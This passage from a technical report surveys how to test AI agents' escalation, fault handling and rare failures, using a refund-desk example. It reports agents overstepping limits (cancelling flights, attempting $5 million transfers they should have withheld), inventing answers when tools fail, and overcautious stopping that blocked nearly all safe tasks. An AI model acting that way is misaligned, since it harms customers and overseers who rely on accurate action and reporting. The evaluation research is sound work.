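These scores are apparently pass@3, which is generous here because a refund agent gets one attempt per customer. A score of 80% over three runs would mean a single-run rate of about 42% if all tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, or 80% if some tasks always succeeded and the rest always failed. The true rate lies somewhere between.

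### Pairs of cases

HiL-Bench has no tasks that the agent should complete without asking a question. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the work. In the other, a single change, such as a missing tool or a registry entry that contradicts a file, means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random with probability a scores a × (1 − a) on average, which is at most 25%.

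Among 17 models, none newer than spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back in 65.4% of the others, while Opus completed 76.5% and held back in 79.0%. A shop with few triggers and a small refund team might well prefer Gemini, and one whose agent can move large sums might prefer Opus.

Liu and colleagues also checked the logs for the action that the agent should have withheld. This catches agents that act first and apologize afterwards. In one case, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had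 received it in a tool's output. It is hard to know whether those agents overlooked the reason or ignored it.

Some triggers involve only a lack of permission, as when the refund agent knows everything it needs to pay 900 dollars but isn't authorized to. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) included 54 such cases among 120 hazardous scenarios, along with 24 controls in which the user supplied whatever had been missing. It reports together how often the agent stopped when it should, how often it completed the safe tasks, and how often it named the reason when it stopped.

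When the researchers added a cautious instruction to GPT-4o, an older model, it stopped in 83% of the hazardous scenarios, up from 53%. But it completed only 1 of the 24 safe control tasks, down from 19, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Without the controls, the instruction would have looked like a clear success. This side effect depends on the model, though. With the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped in 82% of the hazardous scenarios, up from 80%, and completed 15 of the safe tasks, up from 11.

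### When a transfer is the right answer

In eight scenarios of τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, the correct outcome is a transfer to a person. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini handled these scenarios correctly in 30 of 32 runs, and it did equally well when the simulated customers were impatient. But in a broader set of 240 runs, its transfers rose from 17 with cooperative customers to 87 with impatient ones, who insulted the agent, threatened to sue or told it to hurry. Impatience doesn't change what a customer needs, so most of the extra 70 transfers were probably false escalations, which a test limited to scenarios that require a transfer would have missed.

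Newer tests still find this weakness. *XYEval* (2026) describes an agent that knew the policy but transferred a customer who demanded a supervisor over a flight they had already taken.

Testers need to grade the transfer itself. τ-bench mostly compares the final state of a database with the expected one, so an agent that does nothing can pass when the right response leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent would score 38% on the airline tasks. *SCOPE* (2026) has workable rules for grading transfers. One check uses the whole conversation to determine whether a transfer was warranted, and a second uses only the agent's last reply to determine whether it made one. Opening a ticket for a specialist counts as a transfer, but giving the customer a phone number does not. Testers can also vary how the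 customer responds. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, some simulated callers refuse a transfer, so the agent has to find another way to help or admit that it can't.

The answer key can also be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Some of the removed tasks had keys that contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy prohibited it. When an agent appears to miss a planted trigger, the tester should first check that the trigger was a valid reason to escalate.

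### Why high trigger rates flatter an agent

Suppose an agent escalates 80% of triggers and 2% of ordinary cases. The table shows what happens to 100,000 requests as triggers become rarer.

| Share of triggers | Triggers escalated | False escalations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 1,980 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |

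The agent behaves the same way in every row, but a score built like Ask-F1 that counts cases instead of questions would fall from 88% in the first row to 7% in the last. In the last row, the refund desk receives 2,078 tickets a month and finds a real trigger in about one of every 26. Checking them all could still be worth the money under the cost rule, since 2,078 checks at 5 dollars each cost much less than 80 wrong refunds at 900 dollars each. But people who rarely find a real trigger tend to miss the ones that are there, so the desk would miss some of the 80.

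Most published tests fall near the top of the table or above it. With an added software check before each action, GPT-4o stopped in 108 of Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's 120 hazardous scenarios and failed to complete 2 of the 24 safe ones. If those two count as false escalations, its precision was 98%. At the same rates, precision would fall to about 1% if only 1 scenario in 1,000 were hazardous. Because the test had only 24 safe scenarios, the actual rate of false escalations could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%.

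HiL-Bench doesn't measure how often a model asks needless questions on fully specified tasks, because every task in it has something missing. Opus 4.6 asked roughly two needless questions per SQL task, but the gaps in those tasks may have prompted them. If it also asked two on every fully specified task, and only 1 task in 1,000 had blockers, its precision would drop from 54% to about 0.1%, though it would probably ask fewer.

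### What to put in the test, and what to report

The shop needs one set of planted triggers to measure how often the agent catches a reason to escalate, and another of ordinary requests to measure false escalations. About 250 planted triggers would measure an escalation rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points, and 299 handled without a miss would support a miss rate below 1%. The ordinary set has to be much larger. To keep precision near 50% when 1 request in 1,000 contains a trigger, an agent that catches 80% of triggers can escalate only about 0.08% of ordinary requests. Showing that takes roughly 3,700 ordinary requests with no false escalations.

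Ordinary cases are easy to collect, because the shop can replay last month's requests in a copy of its systems where no money moves. A few of them will be real triggers that nobody labelled, so a person should check each case the agent escalates before counting it as a false escalation. The replayed requests should be a random sample of real traffic. Matched pairs are better for finding out what an agent reacts to, but their ordinary versions resemble triggers unusually closely, so the agent will probably escalate them more often than a typical T-shirt refund.

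Mixing the two sets so that fewer than one case in ten is a trigger also keeps an agent from scoring well just by treating every case as suspect. The sets still need separate scores. A useful report gives the miss rate for each kind of trigger and the false-escalation rate on ordinary requests, with both rates measured on single runs and the number of cases stated. The shop can then calculate precision for its own trigger rate. It may not know that rate well, and precision depends heavily on it. For the agent in the table, precision is 4% at 1 trigger in 1,000 and 0.4% at 1 in 10,000.

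## Fault injection, from hardware to the tools agents call

Testers can also create a reason to escalate by breaking something the agent depends on. If the warehouse database stops responding, the refund agent can't look up a returned camera's weight, so even an ordinary request should make it escalate. This technique is called fault injection. Engineers developed it for computers with backup components, mainly to estimate a quantity known as coverage.

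### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a system recovers, given that a fault has occurred. Bouricius and colleagues at IBM introduced the idea in 1969, when they modelled computers that replace a failed module with a spare. Suppose one unit does the work while a second waits to replace it, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the switch between them always works, the system fails only when both units fail, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If the switch works 95% of the time, then:

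probability of system failure = 0.01 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0006

The system now fails about six times as often, and the switch causes five of every six failures. A spare that never broke would lower the figure only to 0.0005, while raising coverage to 99% would lower it to 0.0002.

For a fallback path, coverage is one minus the probability of failure on demand. At the refund desk, for example, hiring a second expert on camera fraud helps the shop little if the agent often fails to pass cases to the experts.

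Waiting for natural faults is as slow as waiting for natural triggers. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, therefore proposed injecting physical faults into a prototype of the system. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since studied using fault injection to estimate coverage for digital control systems in power plants.

### The parts of an experiment

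A fault injection experiment has six parts, which the refund agent can illustrate.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault model | The kind of error | The warehouse record shows a wrong weight |
| Location | The component it affects | The tool that reads warehouse records |
| Timing | When it starts | After the agent has greeted the customer |
| Persistence | How long it lasts | Until somebody repairs it |
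| Activation | Whether the system uses the faulty part | The agent opens the record |
| Observed outcome | What happens next | The agent pays, or a ticket arrives |

Coverage counts only the runs in which the injected fault is activated, which is easy to overlook. Suppose testers corrupt the record in 100 runs. The agent never opens it in 20 of them and handles 60 of the other 80 correctly, so coverage is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Counting the 20 unaffected runs as successes would give 80%, and counting them as failures would give 60%.

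Experiment outcomes need to be classified with similar care. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, point out that every experiment stops at some time limit, so a system that would have recovered a minute later counts as a failure. They also distinguish errors that a system detects and handles from undetected errors that do no visible harm. An undetected error may still be in the system, or another mechanism may have removed it by chance. For example, if the refund agent pays the right amount from a corrupted record, it may have guessed correctly without detecting the corruption.

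Coverage, like the probability of failure on demand, depends on the mix of faults and workloads. To limit bias, the 1993 paper therefore recommends sampling both at random from those the system will meet in operation.

### Error handlers that nobody ran

Software also has fallback paths, in the code that runs when something goes wrong. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined how often this code is behind serious failures. They randomly sampled 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

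In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error it could have survived and reported it correctly, but the code that should have handled the error did the wrong thing. Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the handler did nothing except perhaps write to a log, shut down the whole cluster in response to too broad a class of errors, or still contained a programmer's note such as "TODO". In another 23%, the handler was so wrong that running each of its lines once in a test, or reviewing the code more carefully, would have exposed the fault. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of all the failures in the sample.

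Yuan and colleagues sampled failures, and an error that a handler deals with properly seldom leads to a failure report, so the 92% doesn't estimate how often error handlers fail. To estimate how often handlers work, testers have to start from the faults. Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*. They triggered errors in 339 error-handling blocks in three large Java applications and found that 18 (5%) were resilient, meaning that the program behaved as if nothing had gone wrong.

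That standard is stricter than a fallback path needs. A handler that displays a clear error message fails it, but for a refund agent, a clear error followed by a ticket could be the right response. Yuan and colleagues' findings are more directly useful to the shop. The shop may have an instruction, such as "if the warehouse record is unavailable, open a ticket", that no agent has ever had to follow. Making the record unavailable once in a test would show whether the agent's login for the ticketing software still works.

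### MCP-Injector

Most agents call tools through a software interface, where testers can insert a program that alters the results. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-Injector, a program of this kind for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It reads each tool call, determines whether to inject a fault, alters or withholds the result if so, and records what it did. Testers don't have to change the agent or the tool.

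The team wanted its mix of faults to resemble the problems people report. It collected discussions from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools and kept 57,240 threads after filtering. A language model sorted these by the kind of failure and how long it lasted, and its labels agreed well with those of two researchers on a sample of 117. About three quarters of the threads described no failure. The team based the mix of injected faults on 13,824 clear reports from the rest. The six types below are MCP-Injector's six operators.

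| Fault | What the agent receives | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | A well-formed result with some words changed | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Nothing, however long it waits | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Data of the wrong type | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | The result, 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | The result with a few characters changed | 1.4% |

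In 91% of these reports, the fault was permanent, so retrying would not have helped until somebody fixed it. Most of the rest were intermittent, and under 1% of reports described faults that disappeared after a single call. Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress test because people are more likely to report persistent, reproducible faults. The mix probably also contains too few silent faults, since people can't report wrong values they haven't noticed.

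The experiment used two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: without MCP-Injector, with it passing everything through unchanged, and with it injecting faults. That made 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. Another model graded the results, and the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the pass-through to 3.23 with faults.

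Runs that crashed or timed out scored zero, but they explain little of the 60% overall fall in score. Among tasks that finished both with and without injected faults, the score still fell by 57%. Most agents therefore finished but gave much worse answers. In 12% of the fault runs, no fault fired, often because the agent never called a tool. Without those runs, the overall fall is 67%.

The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one, and it finished fewer of its fault runs (91.1%, compared with 95.6%). But the 95% interval for the difference in the share kept runs from 39 percentage points lower for the larger model to 37 points higher, so either model could have a useful advantage. The two models also scored almost equally without faults, so these tasks left little room for any extra ability in the larger one to show. The larger model also met more faults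 per run (4.6, compared with 3.9). The result is a good reason not to assume that a bigger model will cope better with faults, but it's weak evidence about today's strongest models.

The framework may matter more. LangChain agents lost less than agents in the other two frameworks, but the difference was barely significant, and LangChain agents encountered far fewer faults than agents in one of those frameworks.

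The scores make it hard to judge how the agents should have behaved. If a tool is permanently down and has no substitute, no agent can finish the task, so part of the fall from 8.08 to 3.23 was probably unavoidable. In two of the frameworks, agents ended the run with a message more often than they retried the failed tool, and that message could have been an honest report of the fault or an invented answer. Iannillo and colleagues excluded workflows with a person in them, so an agent had nobody to escalate to, and an honest report would probably have received a low score for completion. An answer without evidence could still score well. In one run, an agent did every unit conversion from memory instead of calling the tool, and received 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Relying on memory is harmless when converting miles to kilometres, but a refund agent that filled in a missing deduction this way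 would be inventing the figure.

### Loud and quiet faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes noticing a fault from acting on it and recovering. In 1,920 trials with six models, agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error (a loud fault) and 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value (a quiet fault). They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If false reports are equally common when there is a real fault, the agents actually noticed about 88% of the loud faults and 44% of the quiet ones. A prompt telling them to check after every call did not close the gap between loud and quiet faults.

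*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern across five agent configurations and twelve kinds of fault. The agents passed 92% of the tests where a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of those where it returned bad data.

The first study also shows why fault-free runs are needed as a baseline. Even without faults, two runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate of 60% would have been nearly the best the agents could do. Of the injected faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. That fault is permanent, and for many tasks the right response would be to hand the case over.

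### Retries and repeated actions

Some faults warrant a retry, and a refund agent that escalated all of them would overwhelm staff. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested how well agents cope with such faults in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Its 1,280 runs used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In the faulty conditions, roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls failed. A simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

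"Recovered" here mostly means that the agent tried again. Gupta's injector returns an error message if a retry can fix the fault, and altered data if it can't. Agents therefore get a clearer warning about faults they can fix by retrying than about faults more likely to need a person. The customer-support tasks include a tool for escalating a ticket, and some tasks require the agent to use it. But the benchmark checks only whether the final records match the task's goal, so an agent that escalated because a suspended account had blocked its tools would fail unless the task already required an escalation.

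Retrying is riskier when the action may already have happened. The refund agent might submit a 150-dollar refund and lose the connection before the confirmation arrives. If it retries, the customer may receive 300 dollars, and if it assumes success, the customer may receive nothing. The usual protection is idempotency, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. Each payment carries an identifier, and the payment system ignores a second request with the same identifier.

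In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how far this protection goes by injecting ten kinds of fault into software that carries out an agent's actions, with 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. The target system kept its own record of what had happened. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, three simpler versions of the software each repeated the action 117 times, while the full version never did. When Xu switched off the step that consults the target after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software could no longer determine whether the action had taken place.

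A payment whose outcome is unknown is a good reason to call a person, but Xu's definition of recovery requires the software to reach the correct final state without human help. When the faults kept the full version from saving its own evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved rather than mark them as complete. That seems sensible, and a shop would want someone to review those 75 cases, but the study doesn't test whether they would reach a person.

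Xu's experiments also bear on the handoff itself, because they tested adding an alert, updating a ticket and changing the status of a case. When a confirmation was lost or late, the simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update. They never repeated a status change, because that action worked only if the case still had the expected earlier status. A refund desk with the same weakness could receive two tickets for one camera, and two workers could each approve the payment. The trials replayed 96 recorded model responses to 24 invented cases, so they reveal a lot about this software but very little about how a model would react to a lost or late confirmation.

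### Faults in the model's replies and in messages

A fault can also occur in the agent's own model. Gou Tan and colleagues built AgentChaos, which alters a model's responses before the rest of the agent system receives them, for example by cutting them short or replacing them with a server error. It has 65 fault settings. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, these faults lowered the success rate of MapCoder, which passes work down a fixed chain of agents, by 46 to 49 percentage points. Three other agent systems lost 15 to 24 points.

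In the figures on the project's website, MapCoder was the most fragile of these designs with all four models tested, but the order of the other three changed from model to model. The figures therefore don't support the website's claim that the ranking was identical with every model. They do support the weaker conclusion that changing MapCoder's model made little difference to its fragility. Shortened responses did the most damage, apparently because they looked like valid output, whereas the systems detected crashes and retried.

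AgentChaos measures only whether the system solves the task. Its persistent faults, which affect every model call, can also prevent the agent from escalating. If the refund agent's model returns only errors, the agent can't decide to stop, so the software around it has to open the ticket. Testers need to check separately that it does.

In systems with several agents, messages between them can fail too. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 15,882 faults to such messages, and 80.2% of the affected runs failed. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent: the work went on with no immediate sign of trouble. The silent share was 76.2% when a message arrived with some of its content missing, but zero when the message that passed evidence to the next agent never arrived.

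A handoff to a person probably has the same weakness. If the desk expects a ticket that never comes, someone may ask about it, but a ticket missing the parcel's weight looks like an ordinary request for 900 dollars.

Workflows with a single route for the evidence succeeded in about 3% of the fault runs, while a workflow with an extra direct branch succeeded in 53.0%. The design largely guaranteed that advantage, because the branch carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. Even so, switching to the workflow with the branch rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching the model rescued at most 4.5%. For the refund shop, the equivalent would be a link in every ticket to the original warehouse record, so that the worker can find a weight that the ticket omits. The link is useless if the warehouse database is what failed, and Zhou and colleagues likewise found that evidence recovery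 stopped working when the fault reached every route.

### What a correct handoff would score

Suppose an agent in each study had met a fault it couldn't safely work around, stopped, and told a person.

| Study | Where the fault strikes | Main measure | Likely result for that agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues | Tool results | Graded quality of the task | Low score |
| Gupta | Tool results | Final state of the records | Failure, unless the task required escalation |
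| AgentChaos | The model's responses | Tasks solved | Failure |
| Xu | Actions and their records | Repeated, lost and unresolved actions | Not a recovery |
| Zhou and colleagues | Messages between agents | Task success | Failure, but not a silent one |
| *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* | Tool results | Noticing, acting and recovering | Credit for noticing |

These measures suit developers who need to know whether an agent can finish the job despite a brief outage. But a team that used them to choose a refund agent could easily end up with one that guesses when its tools fail.

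*AgentFaultBench* (2026) comes closer. Its agents create issues and reports in a real installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. According to its description, stopping and reporting may be right when the agent lacks permission, even though the task fails. An automatic rule checks whether the agent acknowledged the problem, but not whether it explained an unresolved problem well enough for somebody to act on it. No person or queue receives the report.

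### An experiment that would score escalation

The refund shop could build the missing test from a case its agent handles well, such as the 150-dollar lens. The shop's rules forbid a refund without the deduction given in the warehouse's inspection record. The testers would run the same requests under four conditions.

| Condition | Right response |
|---|---|
| The inspection record is available | Pay |
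| The first attempt to read it fails, and later ones work | Try again, then pay |
| The record stays unavailable, but an approved copy exists | Read the copy, then pay |
| The record stays unavailable, and there is no copy | Don't pay, and open a ticket |

Only the last condition should trigger escalation. Escalation under any other condition is false, and each row shows a different fault in the agent's judgement. An agent that escalates when everything works is too cautious in general, but one that falsely escalates only in the second row gives up too soon.

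The two checks for planted triggers apply here too, with the inspection record as the missing fact. The testers also have to send their own ticket through the handoff channel and confirm that it arrives. Otherwise they can't tell an agent that never tried to escalate from one whose ticket got lost. They should determine the outcome from the payment log and the ticket queue, because an agent can claim to have told a colleague when it hasn't.

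Here are invented results for 300 runs in the last condition:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never tried to read the record | 36 |
| It paid anyway | 40 |
| It stopped but opened no ticket | 34 |
| It opened a ticket that lacked necessary facts | 19 |
| It opened a complete ticket | 171 |

The fault took effect in 264 runs. The agent failed nearly all of them when scored on completed refunds, but succeeded in 85% when scored on avoiding a wrong payment. A complete ticket arrived in only 65%, and if the refund team handles 95% of those properly, coverage for the whole path is about 62%. The 36 runs in which the agent never looked at the record need a separate review, because repairing the fallback path won't stop an agent from paying without checking the deduction.

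Suppose the agent also escalated 6 of 300 requests when the record was available, and 45 of 300 when only the first attempt failed. The false-escalation rate is then 2% in normal operation but 15% during brief outages. The higher rate would apply to every customer who writes during a brief outage, so it could greatly affect how large the refund desk needs to be.

To support a failure rate below 1%, the shop needs 299 clean runs in which the fault took effect. If 12% of runs avoid the fault, as in the MCP-Injector experiment, it needs about 340 runs in total. Loud and quiet faults need separate counts, because an agent that handles error messages well may still miss wrong values. For a quiet version of the last condition, the testers could make the record show a deduction larger than the price of the lens. The agent could notice that error, whereas even a careful person would not question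 a plausible wrong figure. Two tests can inject the same fault and still give the agent different evidence, a problem that *SSCBench* (2026) addresses.

Once the agent passes with a working ticket queue, the testers can break the queue too, by making the ticketing tool return an error, lose its confirmation, or drop the field with the deduction. The most important variant takes down the inspection records and the ticket queue together, since both may depend on the same database or login service. Nobody can then receive the case, so the agent can at best leave the money where it is, tell the customer that the decision will take longer, and save a note where the refund team will look when the systems return.

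## Estimating rare misses without waiting for them

An agent that handles almost every planted trigger and injected fault correctly may still miss a few, and repeating the tests until those misses turn up is slow even in a simulator. Suppose the refund agent receives the same request for 900 dollars again and again. Because it chooses its words partly at random, it pays without asking in one run out of a million. Direct sampling, also known as Monte Carlo sampling, means running the case many times and counting the misses. If m is the probability of a miss and e is the relative error the tester will accept, direct sampling takes:

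runs = (1 − m) / (m × e²)

If m is one in a million and e is 10%, the test needs 100 million runs, which cost a million dollars at one cent each. A tester who stops after 10,000 runs will see no miss 99% of the time. The zero-failure bound then gives an upper limit of about 1 in 3,300, which is 300 times the true rate.

Around 1950, physicists simulating radiation passing through thick shields had the same problem, because almost none of their simulated particles got through. They developed two methods to deal with it. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate for this. Splitting divides a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common.

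### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability that the agent produces a particular run x, from the first word to the last. Let S(x) be the probability of the same run from a skewed version of the agent, which the tester has altered so that it misses more often. If miss(x) is 1 for a run with a miss and 0 for any other, then:

m = Σ P(x) × miss(x) = Σ S(x) × [P(x)/S(x)] × miss(x)

The second sum multiplies and divides each term by S(x), which leaves the value unchanged but makes it an average over runs of the skewed version. The tester can therefore run the skewed version, give each miss the weight P(x)/S(x), and divide the total weight by the number of runs. This estimate is right on average as long as the skewed version can produce every miss that the real agent can.

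Suppose the agent can miss in two ways. In 0.8 runs per million it overlooks the 200-dollar limit, and in 0.2 runs per million it gets round the limit by making several smaller payments. A good skewed version makes these mistakes in 40% and 10% of its runs, respectively. Every miss then has a weight of 2 in a million, and 1,000 runs give an estimate close to one in a million, with a typical error of 3%. Direct sampling would need a billion runs to match that error.

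Now suppose the skewed version overlooks the limit in 49.99% of its runs and splits the payment in only 0.01%. It still misses half the time, so it looks just as useful. But in nine out of ten batches of 1,000 runs, no payment is split and the estimate is about 0.8 in a million. In most of the other batches, a single split payment with a huge weight raises the estimate to about 2.8 in a million. The average over many batches is still correct, but the typical error of one batch is 63%. A tester with only one batch would probably see hundreds of misses with equal weights and have no reason to suspect a problem.

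### Splitting

Splitting needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. The tester sets a series of levels for the score and starts, say, 1,000 runs. The tester keeps the runs that reach the first level and copies them until there are 1,000 again. Each copy continues towards the second level with fresh random choices, and the process repeats at each later level. The estimate is the product of the shares of runs that reached each level.

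A probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of 0.1. With 1,000 samples per step, each step has a squared relative error of 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The squared errors of independent steps roughly add up, so the total is 0.054 and the relative error is about 23%. This takes 6,000 samples in total, while direct sampling would need about 18.5 million for the same precision.

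The real error is larger than in this ideal case, because the 1,000 samples at the second step are copies of about 100 survivors and share their histories. The levels also need to be close together. Two steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reached from the level before and 3,000 samples, would give an error of 82%. If some runs go straight from the lowest level to failure, splitting does little to help find them.

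### Aircraft and cars

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. A learning program controls the random events in a simulated encounter between aircraft. It earns a reward for bringing about a near collision and loses points for relying on unlikely events. The result is a plausible route to failure. A shop could use the same approach to learn which customer behavior leads its agent to miss triggers, but not how often the agent misses them, because finding one likely route doesn't give the combined probability of all the others.

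Car researchers have used importance sampling to estimate actual rates. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017) studied crashes in which another driver cuts in too closely. They fitted a statistical model to recorded lane changes, skewed it towards dangerous ones, and reweighted the results. They reported that their simulations exposed a modelled automated car to such events 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. Feng and colleagues (2023) reported a speedup of 1,000 to 100,000 times with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic that had learned when to behave dangerously. O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) tested a complete driving system in simulation, including its neural networks, and gained a speedup of 2 to 20 times over direct sampling.

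The speed-up figures use different baselines, and a speed-up usually grows as the event gets rarer, so the largest figure doesn't identify the best method. All three depend on a model of how people drive. If reckless cut-ins are twice as common on real roads as in the model, an estimate of the crashes they cause will be about half the true figure, and running more simulations won't correct it. The refund shop has the same problem with triggers, and probably has less data on them than these researchers had on lane changes.

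### Rare prompts

A language model's failure can be rare because few prompts cause it or because a given prompt causes it only occasionally. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the first case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random text to small models with one, two or four layers and always took the most likely next token, so the prompt was the only source of randomness. They then estimated how often a model would output a chosen token, which happened between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, and the researchers checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion direct samples.

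Importance sampling was the most accurate method. It searches for prompts that make the chosen token more likely and then reweights them. The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the numbers inside the model and extends it into the tail. It was less accurate, but Wu and Hilton still consider it promising because it can give an estimate even when a search finds no example of the failure.

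Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, combined both kinds of chance. They measured a separate probability of bad behavior for each prompt and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger deployment. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

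The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the highest failure probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in 10⁶ answers, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, with ten times as many prompts. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, so the riskiest prompt will fail in about 1 in 460 answers and 1 in 60, respectively.

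In tests of prompts seeking help with dangerous substances, the team used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to decide how many people a refund desk needs. Each forecast depends on the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so one unusual prompt can shift it. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than generating and judging thousands of answers to each prompt.

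### Rare answers to one prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to measure the risk of each prompt. They first showed that a single answer per prompt is a misleading measure of that risk. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

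The team built the skewed version for importance sampling by comparing the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding the difference to its activations as it generated answers. In some versions, the skewed model wrote only the first few tokens and the original wrote the rest, which kept the importance weights from varying too much. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

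The same study shows how much wording matters. Another model rephrased each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A precise estimate for one wording of a refund request could therefore be badly wrong for the next customer's wording. Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rephrased requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But they divided the requests at random, so both groups presumably contained versions of the same originals, and predicting the risk of entirely new requests is harder.

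Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a method from physics. They repeatedly cut an answer at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the change in a way that favors rare answers. They used this to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

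The skewed versions of the model used in importance sampling can be hard to build. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids them with a form of splitting that chemists have used since the 1990s to simulate how proteins bind. Every word comes from the original model, and the method only changes which partial answers get more continuations.

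Suppose a tester starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, the tester sorts the partial answers into bins by how likely each seems to fail. Say 98 look ordinary and 2 look risky. The tester then fills each bin with 50 answers by drawing copies of those already in it. The ordinary bin keeps its total weight of 0.98, so each of its answers now has a weight of 0.0196. The risky bin keeps its 0.02, or 0.0004 for each answer. All 100 answers continue to the next checkpoint, where the tester sorts and copies them again. At the end, the tester adds up the weights of the answers that failed. If no later checkpoint changes the weights and the failures are 5 of the 50 risky answers, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Without the sorting and copying, a sample of 100 answers would have had only an 18% chance of including any failure at that rate.

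The estimate is unbiased because the copying leaves the expected weight of every partial answer unchanged. Suppose a partial answer has weight w in a bin with total weight W, and the tester draws k copies from that bin. Each draw picks this answer with probability w/W, and each copy gets weight W/k, so the expected total weight of its copies is k × (w/W) × (W/k), which is w. Since the original model writes all the continuations, the estimate has the same average as direct sampling. Badly chosen bins make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

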